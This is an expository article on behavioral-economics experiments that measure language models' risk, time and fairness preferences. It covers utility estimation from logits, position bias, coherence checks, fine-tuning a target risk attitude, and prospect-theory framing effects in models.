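# Behavioral-Economics Experiments on Language Models: Risk, Time and Fairness Preferences

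## Measuring preferences through choices, in people and in language models

Behavioral-economics experiments ask language models to make the same choices that economists ask people to make, such as between a sure sum and a gamble, a payment today and a larger one next year, or an even and an uneven split of money. Researchers use the answers to estimate how the model trades off risk, delay and fairness. Interest in such experiments grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the tests come from an experimental tradition several decades older.

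An influential early proposal uses the model as a stand-in for people. Economists give *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational chooser, money, information and tastes, then work out what he would do. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) propose doing the same with a language model, which they call *Homo silicus*. The researcher describes a situation in words, runs the model and records the answer. This might work because models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people haggle, complain about prices and explain their decisions, and from the social-science literature. Horton and colleagues see the exercise as closer to theory than to data collection. A simulation can suggest a hypothesis or expose a flaw in a design, but researchers still need human participants to support a claim about people.

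Other researchers give models the same tests to learn about the models themselves. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure a model's default preference, which is the preference its choices show when the prompt leaves the trade-off open. In this kind of study, a gap between the model's answers and human answers is a finding, whereas researchers who use models to study people treat it as an error and may try to close it with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a described person. A persona prompt would interfere with measuring the model's default preference.

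### What economists mean by a preference

In everyday speech a preference is a kind of liking, but economists use the word for a ranking of options, which an observer can infer from a person's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how economists removed feelings from the definition. They once supposed that people pursue pleasure and prefer whatever yields more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the method of inferring a ranking from choices.

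A utility function summarises such a ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally 30, 20 and 10. They describe the person's choices and don't measure how much the person enjoys tea.

Some patterns of choice can't be summarized this way. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. A dealer can trade her from A to C, then to B, then back to A, leaving her 30 cents poorer with the same stamp. No three numbers fit her choices, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Economists therefore require preferences to be transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

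Whether a machine can have preferences depends on what preferences are, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are mental phenomena, as real as electrons, and more than a redescription of behavior. On the mentalist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, machines have no such mental states, but their behavior may still fit the pattern of choosing by a ranking. Francesco Guala takes a position between mentalism and behaviorism, holding that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and that many different mechanisms could produce. A neural network might be one of those mechanisms, if one grants it beliefs. The experiments can leave this dispute unsettled because they require only preferences in the thin sense of choices that fit a ranking, though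 it is an open question whether a given model's choices are consistent enough to meet even that standard.

### Risk, delay and fairness in numbers

Suppose a coin flip pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Its expected value, the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability, is $50. A risk-neutral chooser goes by expected value alone, and so would take the flip over a sure $49 and a sure $51 over the flip. Many people would settle for less. If someone takes any sure sum above $40 and flips the coin for any sum below it, then $40 is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values exactly as much as the gamble. Her risk premium is the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, divided by the expected value: (40 − 50) / 50, or −20%. A negative figure marks a risk-averse chooser. (Many textbooks reverse the sign.)

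Risk aversion can be rational. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, can explain it by assuming that each additional dollar adds less utility than the last. Some philosophers think this explanation is too narrow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four challenges to the claim that the theory captures all rational preferences.

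Intertemporal choices are choices between costs and benefits at different times (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). Someone who finds $100 today as good as $110 in a year has a discount rate of 10% a year. If she would need $150 to wait, her rate is 50%. Frederick and colleagues reviewed three decades of studies on people and found "spectacular variation" in the rates. A later review, *Measuring Time Preferences*, adds that choices between earlier and later money depend partly on things other than time preference. For example, someone who doubts that the later payment will arrive takes the earlier one, however patient she is.

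The classic test of fairness preferences is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept an offer of $2, because $2 is more than nothing, but real people often refuse. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) explains the refusal by inequality aversion, a willingness to give up payoff to make a division more equal. In this model, a player's utility is her own payoff, minus a weight α times the amount by which she is behind, minus a weight β times the amount by which she is ahead. Accepting $2 against the proposer's $8 is worth 2 − 6α to the responder, and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects whenever α is above one third. A player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player when β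 = 0.5.

### How a language model produces a choice

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

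Buchanan and Foster gave their models menus of assets, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of spread), and required them to reply with a single token, the letter of the chosen asset. For example, option A might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B 12% and 20%. The model's choice is a single draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random that draw is. If the probabilities at temperature 1 are 73% for A and 27% for B, then at temperature 0.5 they are about 88% and 12%, and at temperature 0 the answer is always A. An experimenter who reports only the answers at temperature 0 therefore hides how strongly the model favored the chosen asset.

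A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it is given, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that the second rates its answers highly. Training therefore pushes the model both toward likely text and toward text that raters approve of, and either pressure could affect its answers to questions about money.

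The answer also depends on the system prompt and on whether the model reasons before answering. The system prompt is a standing instruction that whoever deploys the model places before the user's message. A system prompt such as "you are a cautious adviser" may well change which portfolio the model chooses. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, so it can calculate an expected value first, while a model that replies with only one letter has no room to do so. Buchanan and Foster used only models without such reasoning, and compared the one-letter choice to fast, associative thinking in people.

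Finally, a model retains nothing from one run to the next unless someone includes the earlier exchange in the prompt. Horton and colleagues could therefore show each simulated respondent four versions of a question about a road-safety budget, with the same four options but a different one presented as the status quo each time. A human subject would soon have noticed that only the status quo changed.

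### What changes from an experiment with people

Economists usually pay their subjects according to what they choose, so a careless or insincere answer costs them money. Experimenters can't pay a model this way. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend stating the usual payment rule anyway, as a hypothetical, so that results remain comparable with those from humans. They conjecture that dropping it would change little, because a model has no interests of its own that would lead it to misreport. They may be right about honesty, but an answer about imaginary dollars is still a stated preference, with no consequences. An experimenter can get closer to a real test by giving the choice consequences, for instance by having the model do the task it picked.

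Sample size also means something different for language models than for people. Researchers usually count each run with a fresh memory as one observation, and runs are quick and cheap. Horton and colleagues completed their experiments in minutes for a trivial sum. But a thousand runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of a thousand people. When the same group asked GPT-4 whether a shop's price increase was fair, varying the size of the increase and the political views in the persona prompt, about half of the combinations produced the same answer in all 100 runs. More runs give a more precise estimate of how one model responds to one prompt, but researchers have to test other wordings and models to learn how those affect the answer.

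Some answers are unusable. For example, earlier models sometimes replied that an AI cannot take part in surveys or accept payment. Of twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported how often they got invalid answers. If a model refuses to answer some questions more often than others, the remaining answers could be skewed.

A model's training text very probably includes the famous experiments, their results and the theories built on them. Horton and colleagues compare an economics student who has memorised the solution to a particular game, and fails when the payoffs change, with one who has learned what a solution is and can find it in a new game. They think models are often more like the second student. In a well-known set of sharing games, models without a persona chose quite differently from the human subjects, although the original paper was almost certainly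 in the training data, so the models were not simply reciting its results. But a model that fails to reproduce the published numbers could still be responding to the recognisable look of a test, which is why careful experimenters change the amounts and the cover story.

### Three readings of a model's choice

Suppose a model chooses a sure $45 over the coin flip for $100. This may be the model's own default, a tendency specific to it that appears whenever the prompt leaves the choice open. Or the model may be imitating people, since most people would take the $45 and the model has learned to write what people write. Or it may be guessing what the user wants, perhaps because a question about gambles sounds like a request for prudent advice.

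These readings can fit the same $45 but differ on what would change it. A default should stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing the question or reordering the options. Buchanan and Foster's evidence on this is mixed. All twelve of their models were risk-averse, to different degrees, and ranked portfolios consistently. But reordering the options, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could alter how strongly a model favored one portfolio over another, enough to affect the choice when two options were nearly tied.

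The imitation account makes a stronger prediction, that the model's answers should match the spread of human answers, mistakes included, even on new tests that no published study describes. When the prompt describes a different group of people, the model's answers should change in the same way that group's answers do. The sharing games that Horton and colleagues ran are evidence against the simple form of this account. In one game, 52% of human subjects chose 400 for each player over an alternative with a larger total. Across the games, models without a persona did not show such a mixture of choices. Llama-3-70B leaned toward selfish choices, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek leaned toward the largest total. These models are from 2024, and later ones may differ. But if all four were copying people in general, it is hard to see why they disagreed so consistently.

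Subjects in human experiments sometimes guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Models may do the same, since post-training rewards answers that people like. Wang and colleagues warn that multiple-choice formats may let a model infer an experiment's purpose and answer to suit it. They found that switching from open answers to multiple choice changed the results of all four models they tested in about half of the games. Guessing could explain this, but so could sensitivity to format. A sharper test would put the same trade-off in an ordinary task, where nothing suggests an experiment. Another would have the user hint at opposite attitudes in different runs, and if the model's choices follow the hints, it is guessing what the user wants.

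The models in the sharing games obeyed almost perfectly when told to care only about fairness, only about the total, or only about their own payoff. This shows that an instruction can override a model's earlier tendencies, but not what those tendencies were. The readings are also compatible with one another. A default may well have begun as imitation that post-training then altered, and the same model might have a firm default about risk but merely guess about fairness.

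The difference matters to forecasters because someone predicting how AI agents will invest, bargain or wait may assume, without noticing it, that they weigh risk, delay and fairness as a person would. Buchanan and Foster point out that people who delegate decisions to a model cannot specify their wishes for every case in advance, so some decisions depend on the model's own attitude, and when many such agents trade in one market, that attitude affects how the market allocates resources. A more intelligent model need not have an attitude closer to ours, because there is no correct answer when two goals conflict. If the choices are imitation, the assumption that models behave like people is roughly safe, and forecasters can use decades of data on people. If the choices are defaults, someone has to measure each new model. If they are guesses, forecasters should look less at the model than at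 who is instructing it and what the instructions inadvertently reveal.

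## From a model's answers to an estimated preference

Estimating a preference means finding the utility function that best accounts for a set of choices. Buchanan and Foster adapted the methods economists use to do this with people. Their estimate depends on decisions made in the process.

### Price lists

The best-known human version uses a price list, a series of choices in which one option improves step by step. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave subjects ten rows, each a choice between two lotteries. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. The larger prize in each lottery had a 1 in 10 chance in the first row, 2 in 10 in the second, and so on until the last row, where B paid $3.85 for certain. Most people start with A and later switch to B, and the row where they switch is the measurement. A risk-neutral person chooses A four times,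 because B's expected value first exceeds A's in the fifth row. Someone who chooses A more than four times is giving up expected value for safety.

Turning the crossover row into a number requires a utility function. A common choice is constant relative risk aversion, u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where x is the payoff and r is the degree of risk aversion. A risk-neutral person has r = 0. At r = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of money. In the sixth row, option A is then worth 0.6√2.00 + 0.4√1.60 = 1.35 and option B is worth 0.6√3.85 + 0.4√0.10 = 1.30, so the person still takes A. In the seventh row, B is worth 1.47 and A is worth 1.37, so the person switches to B. Someone with r = 0.5 should therefore make six safe choices, as should anyone with r between 0.41 and 0.68. Risk aversion is "constant" in the sense that if the experimenter multiplies every prize by 20, both sides of each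 comparison grow by the same factor, so the person should cross over in the same row as before.

People chose more cautiously when larger prizes were real. With small real prizes, about two thirds of Holt and Laury's subjects made more than four safe choices. With cash prizes 20 times as large, about 80% did. But when the large prizes were hypothetical, subjects chose much as they had for small real ones. Hypothetical questions therefore failed to reveal the effect of larger real prizes, which is a concern for research on language models, where the prizes are nearly always hypothetical.

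A price list also gives only a rough interval for each person, and some people answer it inconsistently. On their first list, 28 of the 212 subjects went back from B to A at least once. Price lists work on models too, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses them to find the certainty equivalents of nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. But an experimenter can ask a model far more questions than a person would answer before getting bored, and so can replace the ten rows with hundreds of separate choices and estimate the trade-off much more finely.

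### Menus, letters and mirror images

Buchanan and Foster built their menus from a grid of 170 portfolios, which allows 14,365 pairs. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For the estimates, they excluded pairs in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, because choosing between them involves no trade-off. An algorithm then picked 680 of the remaining pairs (400 for proprietary models) so that the differences in return and in risk varied widely and independently of each other. If extra return always came with a proportional amount of extra risk, the researchers could not separate the weight a model gave to return from the weight it gave to risk.

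Seven of the twelve models, from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral, have open weights that anyone can download and inspect. The five proprietary models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Every prompt ended with the words "I choose Option", so that the natural next token was A or B. With an open-weight model, a single run gives the exact logits of both letters. The proprietary models' logits are mostly unavailable, so the experimenters asked them each estimation question 20 times at temperature 1 and counted how often each letter came up.

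Models often favor an option because of where it stands in the list, which researchers call position bias. To remove it, Buchanan and Foster presented every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Suppose a model's preference for portfolio X over portfolio Y is worth 0.5 logits, and the first position is worth another 1.4. With X first, A's logit exceeds B's by 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9. With Y first, A's logit exceeds B's by −0.5 + 1.4 = 0.9. The model leans toward A both times, and an experimenter who used only one order would conclude that it prefers whichever portfolio happened to come first. Half the difference between the two gaps is 0.5, the preference. Half their sum is 1.4, the bias. (That is a realistic figure: for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, the average bias was 1.38.)

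Position matters most when the model has little other reason to prefer one option. Among the open-weight models, none ever picked the same position in both orders when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. Position decided 14% of the pairs when the choice was a real trade-off between return and risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. Factual tests show a similar pattern. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment that could detect position bias only in models that got roughly 60% to 95% of the questions right, perhaps because position has little chance to affect a model that knows nearly all the answers. Position bias is a particular problem for preference experiments because the informative menus are the ones where the model is nearly indifferent.

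### Sampling as random utility

Around 1970 the economist Daniel McFadden wanted to predict whether commuters would drive, take the bus or use a rail line that did not yet exist. He assumed each traveler picks the option with the highest utility, which he split into two parts. One part depends on things an analyst can observe, such as cost and travel time. The other varies from person to person in ways the analyst can't observe, so he treated it as random. Economists now call this the random utility model. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that officials expected the new San Francisco line to carry about 15% of work trips. His model predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. He added that his team was right partly for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus.

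The model's predictions depend on the distribution of the random part of utility. The Nobel Prize's *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell-shaped curve, leads to an especially simple formula. The probability of choosing an option is exp(v) for that option divided by the sum of exp(v) over all the options, where v is the observable part of an option's utility, up to a scale factor.

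Language models turn logits into probabilities with the same formula, the softmax. If token i has logit u_i and the temperature is τ, its probability is exp(u_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u_j/τ) over every token j in the vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling from a language model is therefore exactly equivalent to a random utility model. Sampling is equivalent to adding τ times a random Gumbel number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. If the random number for token i is e, token i beats token j with probability exp(−exp(−(u_i − u_j)/τ − e)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals and averaging over e gives the softmax formula.

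The equivalence gives the experimenter an advantage over McFadden, who had to infer the observable part of utility from people's choices. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can read the logits directly. The experimenter also knows that the randomness comes from sampling, and can control the amount.

Still, the equivalence doesn't show that a model has preferences, because it holds for every token a language model samples. That includes the word "the" in the middle of a recipe, and few people would say that the model has a preference for "the". Within one prompt, each option gets one number, so the ranking is always transitive. For the model to have a preference in a meaningful sense, its logits across prompts with hundreds of different menus would have to follow from the portfolios' returns and risks by one fixed rule.

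### The fitted utility function

The rule that Buchanan and Foster tried is quadratic utility. A return of x percent has utility x − βx², so each additional point is worth slightly less than the last, and β measures how fast the value falls. Averaging over the possible returns gives a portfolio's utility:

V = expected return − β × (variance + squared expected return)

A positive β means risk aversion, and β = 0 means risk neutrality. The gap between two options' logits should equal κ times the gap between their utilities, where κ is a scale that converts utility into logits. Regressing the logit gaps on the differences in return and in (variance + squared return) gives two slopes, κ and −κβ. Dividing the second slope by the first and reversing the sign gives β.

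Take two portfolios from the grid. A has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and B has 14% and 45%. For A, variance plus squared return is 900 + 100 = 1,000. For B it is 2,025 + 196 = 2,221. B offers 4 more points of return at a cost of 1,221β, so B has the higher utility only if β is below 4/1,221, or about 0.0033. The estimates for four of the models imply the following choices at temperature 1:

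| Model | β | κ | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 52% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 15% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 27% |

Qwen3-8B is almost indifferent. GPT-4o clearly favors the safer portfolio, with a utility gap of 4.5 points that its scale, κ, converts to 1.7 logits. Ministral, in the last row, has the highest β of all twelve models, yet it would choose the riskier portfolio more often than GPT-4o or Gemma 4 would. Its κ is so small that even a large difference in utility barely changes the odds. β determines where a model switches from one option to the other, and κ determines how sharply it switches. At temperature 0, only β would matter, and Ministral would always choose A. Knowing only that one model is "more risk-averse" than another isn't enough to predict which will take more risks.

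The estimates also imply certainty equivalents. At GPT-4o's β, portfolio A is as good as a sure return of about 3.1%, a risk premium of −69%. At Qwen3-8B's β, the sure return is about 7.1% and the premium is −29%. These figures extrapolate somewhat from the fitted curve, because a sure return has a standard deviation of zero and no portfolio on the grid had one below 10%.

β varied nearly fourfold across the twelve models, from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Buchanan and Foster present this as variation among AI developers, but β also differed between models from the same developer. The β of Google's Gemma 2 was about 1.8 times that of its Gemma 4, and the β of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was about 1.9 times that of Llama-3.1-70B.

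Some of the spread comes from the prompt. Putting the same menus in a compact table lowered Ministral's β from 0.0114 to 0.0043 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to risk-neutral. Gemma 4's β hardly changed under any of the three wordings tested. Changing which pairs of portfolios were in the sample made much less difference for any of the open-weight models. So β seems to be fairly stable for some models but to depend on how the question is asked for others.

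### Six coherence checks

A regression will return a β for any set of answers, even inconsistent ones. So Buchanan and Foster ran six checks, each scored from 0 to 1, on whether the choices could come from a single utility function.

| Check | What a coherent chooser does | Range across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treats two identical portfolios alike, whatever their labels | 0.000 to 0.836 |
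| Monotonicity | Favors a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually goes from worse than another to better | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a plainly worse third one joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

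The low reflexivity scores also come from position bias, but they matter little because the model is choosing between identical portfolios. The failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives is more serious. Its score is 2/(1 + f), where f is the factor by which the odds between the two original portfolios change. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means the odds changed about fifteenfold, while Llama-3.1-8B's 0.920 means they changed by about 17%.

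This failure is consistent with the equivalence with random utility, because the softmax guarantees independence only within one prompt. There, the odds of A against B depend only on their own logits, since a third option's logit cancels out. Adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, so the network computes new logits for A and B too. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, isolated this effect in tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic. When a small language model read all the options together in its prompt, one extra option typically changed the odds between the other two by a factor of two to three. For a system that scored each option separately, the odds changed by at most about 3%.

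A model can rank portfolios consistently even when its odds are this unstable, because the ranking depends only on the sign of the logit gap, while the strength of preference depends on its size. Suppose a third option shrinks the gap between A and B from 3 logits to 1. The probability of choosing A over B falls from 95% to 73%, but A is still the favorite. If the gap had started at 0.5, the same shift would have reversed the choice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. With one little-used answer on the list, a model might put 84% on "very important" and 7% on "not very important". Without that answer, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds drop from 12:1 to 5:1, but the order stays the same.

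Irrelevant options also sway people. In the decoy effect, which *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested on language models, adding a product that is worse than one of two rivals, but not worse than the other, draws people toward the rival that beats it. A decoy that is worse than both usually has little effect on people, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that it had little effect on models choosing between job candidates. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio was worse than both of the others, but their low scores may still be consistent with this result, because an index of odds can show a large failure where choice percentages show almost none. A move from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by ten but hardly changes what the model chooses.

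The index also has the weakness of favoring models whose logits barely respond to anything. The three models with the smallest κ scored 0.920, 0.824 and 0.763 on independence, and the model with the largest κ scored lowest of all, although Gemini scored 0.802 with a large κ. Position bias measured in logits can mislead for the same reason. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer on reflexivity, the first position added only 0.17 logits on average in the estimation menus. But a percentage point of return added only 0.039, so coming first had about the same effect as 4.5 percentage points of return.

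The choices were largely transitive, and other studies have found similar results with other kinds of choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a random utility model to forced choices between pairs of outcomes and found that larger language models had more transitive preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices on topics such as countries and policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

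Models can pass this test and still fail a stricter one. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Ordinary transitivity requires only that it pick A over C more than half the time. Common random utility models, in which every option's score gets the same sort of noise, require at least 80%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied this stricter standard, partly to dilemmas about whose lives a self-driving car should spare, and found more violations than noise could explain for every model and dataset. Portfolios may be an easy case, since two numbers describe each option completely. But the result fits Buchanan and Foster's own checks, where the direction of preference is much more dependable than its strength.

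### Installing a known preference

Nobody knows a person's true β, so economists can rarely check an estimate against the truth. With a model, they can try to train in a known value and see whether the method recovers it. Buchanan and Foster did this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, which means training it further on a narrow task. For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap that a chooser with the target β would show, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to that value. They trained one version toward a β of 0.0001, which is practically risk-neutral, and the other toward 0.0045. On menus that were not used in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

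Both estimates are close to their targets, though not quite as close as Buchanan and Foster report. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but one estimate is about four of their reported standard errors from its target, and the other about three and a half. These errors hardly matter in practice, because neither would change the choice in the worked example above, or in most others.

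Training only on the trade-off between risk and return made the models' choices less coherent. The score for independence of irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.920 in the original model to 0.355 in the near-neutral version and 0.587 in the risk-averse one. The experimenters then added penalties for position bias and for letting a worse third option change the odds between the other two, which raised the scores to 0.948 and 0.800, respectively. In three otherwise identical training runs, raising the target scale κ from 1 to 4 cut the score from 0.948 to 0.496, which supports the suspicion that the index partly measures how strongly a model's logits respond to anything.

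The test shows that the estimator works on a model whose utility is quadratic. It can't show that a model without this training has quadratic utility, because the training introduced that formula. The test also shows how easily a default risk attitude can change. The longer of the two training runs took about two and a half hours, so anyone with access to a model's weights and some computing power could change its attitude to risk, at least toward portfolios described in this way.

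### Where the estimate may mislead

A one-letter answer may differ from what the model would have written at length. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, for assistants of that time, first-token probabilities often did not match the written answer, especially on sensitive questions that a model might refuse. Even on the portfolio questions, which are not sensitive, Llama-3.1-70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the answer letters.

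Deliberation can also change the preference itself. When Buchanan and Foster had four of the smaller models explain their reasoning before choosing, β fell by almost half in two of them and rose by about a quarter in the other two. Explaining their reasoning also increased position bias in all four. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value of the first position rose from about 4.5 points of return to about 14.

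Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found the opposite on multiple-choice exams. Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias in almost all models, larger models generally had less of it, and reasoning models had almost none. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, but the kind of question probably explains more. An exam question has a correct answer for the reasoning to find, whereas a choice between two reasonable portfolios does not, so a model that begins by praising option A may keep favoring it. Questions without a correct answer still show some position bias. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presented five possible responses to an international crisis in random order, and Claude chose the first one 22% of the time, rather than the 20% expected without position bias. The effect is small but too large to be chance in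 almost 30,000 answers. It remains uncertain whether a reasoning model would show the same β when it reasons before choosing as when it answers with a single letter.

The choice of domain also matters, because people's attitudes to risk vary between areas of life. Someone who drives recklessly may keep all her savings in a bank account. Menus of expected returns and standard deviations also look like finance textbook exercises, where the standard solution is to trade one against the other. A model that had learned this solution would make smooth, risk-averse choices here, and we might learn little from them about how it would choose between two medical treatments or two ways of fixing a server.

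The quadratic formula is itself an assumption. Utility x − βx² peaks at x = 1/(2β) and then declines, so the formula rates a very high return as worse than a somewhat lower one. The peak is a return of 71% for GPT-4o and only 44% for Ministral. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps on the selected menus, but only 48% to 71% on randomly chosen ones. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model-Independently* (Maier and Rüger, 2010) presents a price list that sorts people into more and less risk-averse without assuming any particular utility function. This method gives an ordering but no β, so it can't predict the odds on a new menu.

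Even a well-estimated β doesn't show why a model avoids risk. In the quadratic formula, a chooser avoids risk only because each extra point of return is worth less than the last. Another chooser might value every point equally but dislike uncertainty itself, subtracting β times the variance from the expected return. The two would make nearly the same choices. In the worked example, the value of β at which the chooser switches portfolios would move only from 0.0033 to 0.0036. A choice without risk could distinguish them, such as one between a certain 10% in each of two years and a certain 20% in one year and nothing in the other, with no compounding. The chooser with diminishing value would prefer the even split, while the one who only dislikes uncertainty would be indifferent. Buchanan and Foster's menus include no such choices.

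## Gambles: framing, losses and probabilities

Buchanan and Foster's quadratic formula uses probabilities as stated and treats a payoff the same whether it is described as a gain or as a smaller loss. Human choices depart from both assumptions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) is the best-known account of these departures, and most experiments on framing in language models use its questions or variations on them.

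### Prospect theory

In the first of a pair of questions, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people flip the coin, even though both questions offer the same final amounts. The sure option leaves her with $1,500, and the coin flip gives her an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

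Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have at the moment, and so they ignore the starting sum. Sensitivity diminishes in both directions, so the first $500 won or lost matters more than the next $500. People are also loss-averse, meaning that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The two psychologists' later paper, *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), expressed this as a value function:

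v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

For the median subject, σ was 0.88 and λ, the degree of loss aversion, was 2.25. People also distort probabilities, giving too much weight to small ones and too little to moderate and large ones. The 1992 paper describes this with a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1 there is no distortion. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, so a 50% chance counts as about 42% for a gain and 45% for a loss, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gain counts as about 14 in 1,000. The value of a simple gamble is w(p) × v(x). For the two questions above, the formulas give:

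| | Sure option | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Gain version | v(500) = 237 | 0.421 × v(1,000) = 184 |
| Loss version | v(−500) = −534 | 0.454 × v(−1,000) = −446 |

The sure option has the higher value in the gain version, and the coin flip has the higher value in the loss version, which matches the human answers. Loss aversion does not cause this reversal, because λ multiplies both numbers in the second row. Loss aversion matters when a single gamble mixes gains and losses. For example, the formulas value a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100 at 26 − 59 = −33, and most people turn it down.

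Together, the two functions produce the fourfold pattern:

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high probability | Avoids risk: takes the sure gain | Seeks risk: gambles to escape the sure loss |
| Low probability | Seeks risk: buys a lottery ticket | Avoids risk: buys insurance |

Most people prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000.

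### Framing effects in language models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve conversational models from 2022 to 2024 the $1,000 and $2,000 questions. These models answer without first working through the problem at length. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same reversal as people in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B always chose the sure option in both versions.

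Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a larger, better-controlled test. Each of their four scenarios puts 600 units at risk, such as people in a disease outbreak or hectares in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third of them, and the gamble saves all or none. They described the same facts in both gain and loss wording for every scenario, randomized the order of the options, and had the models answer without reasoning first.

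| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

In the runs in the last column, the model could first read short cards with information such as cost, timing and side effects. The gap shrank in five of the six models, but this doesn't show that information in general reduces framing effects. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they may have made the safe option look better under either wording. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. Those who opened at most one card showed a gap of 19 points, smaller than any model's gap without cards. The comparison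 is rough because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always answered the gain questions first.

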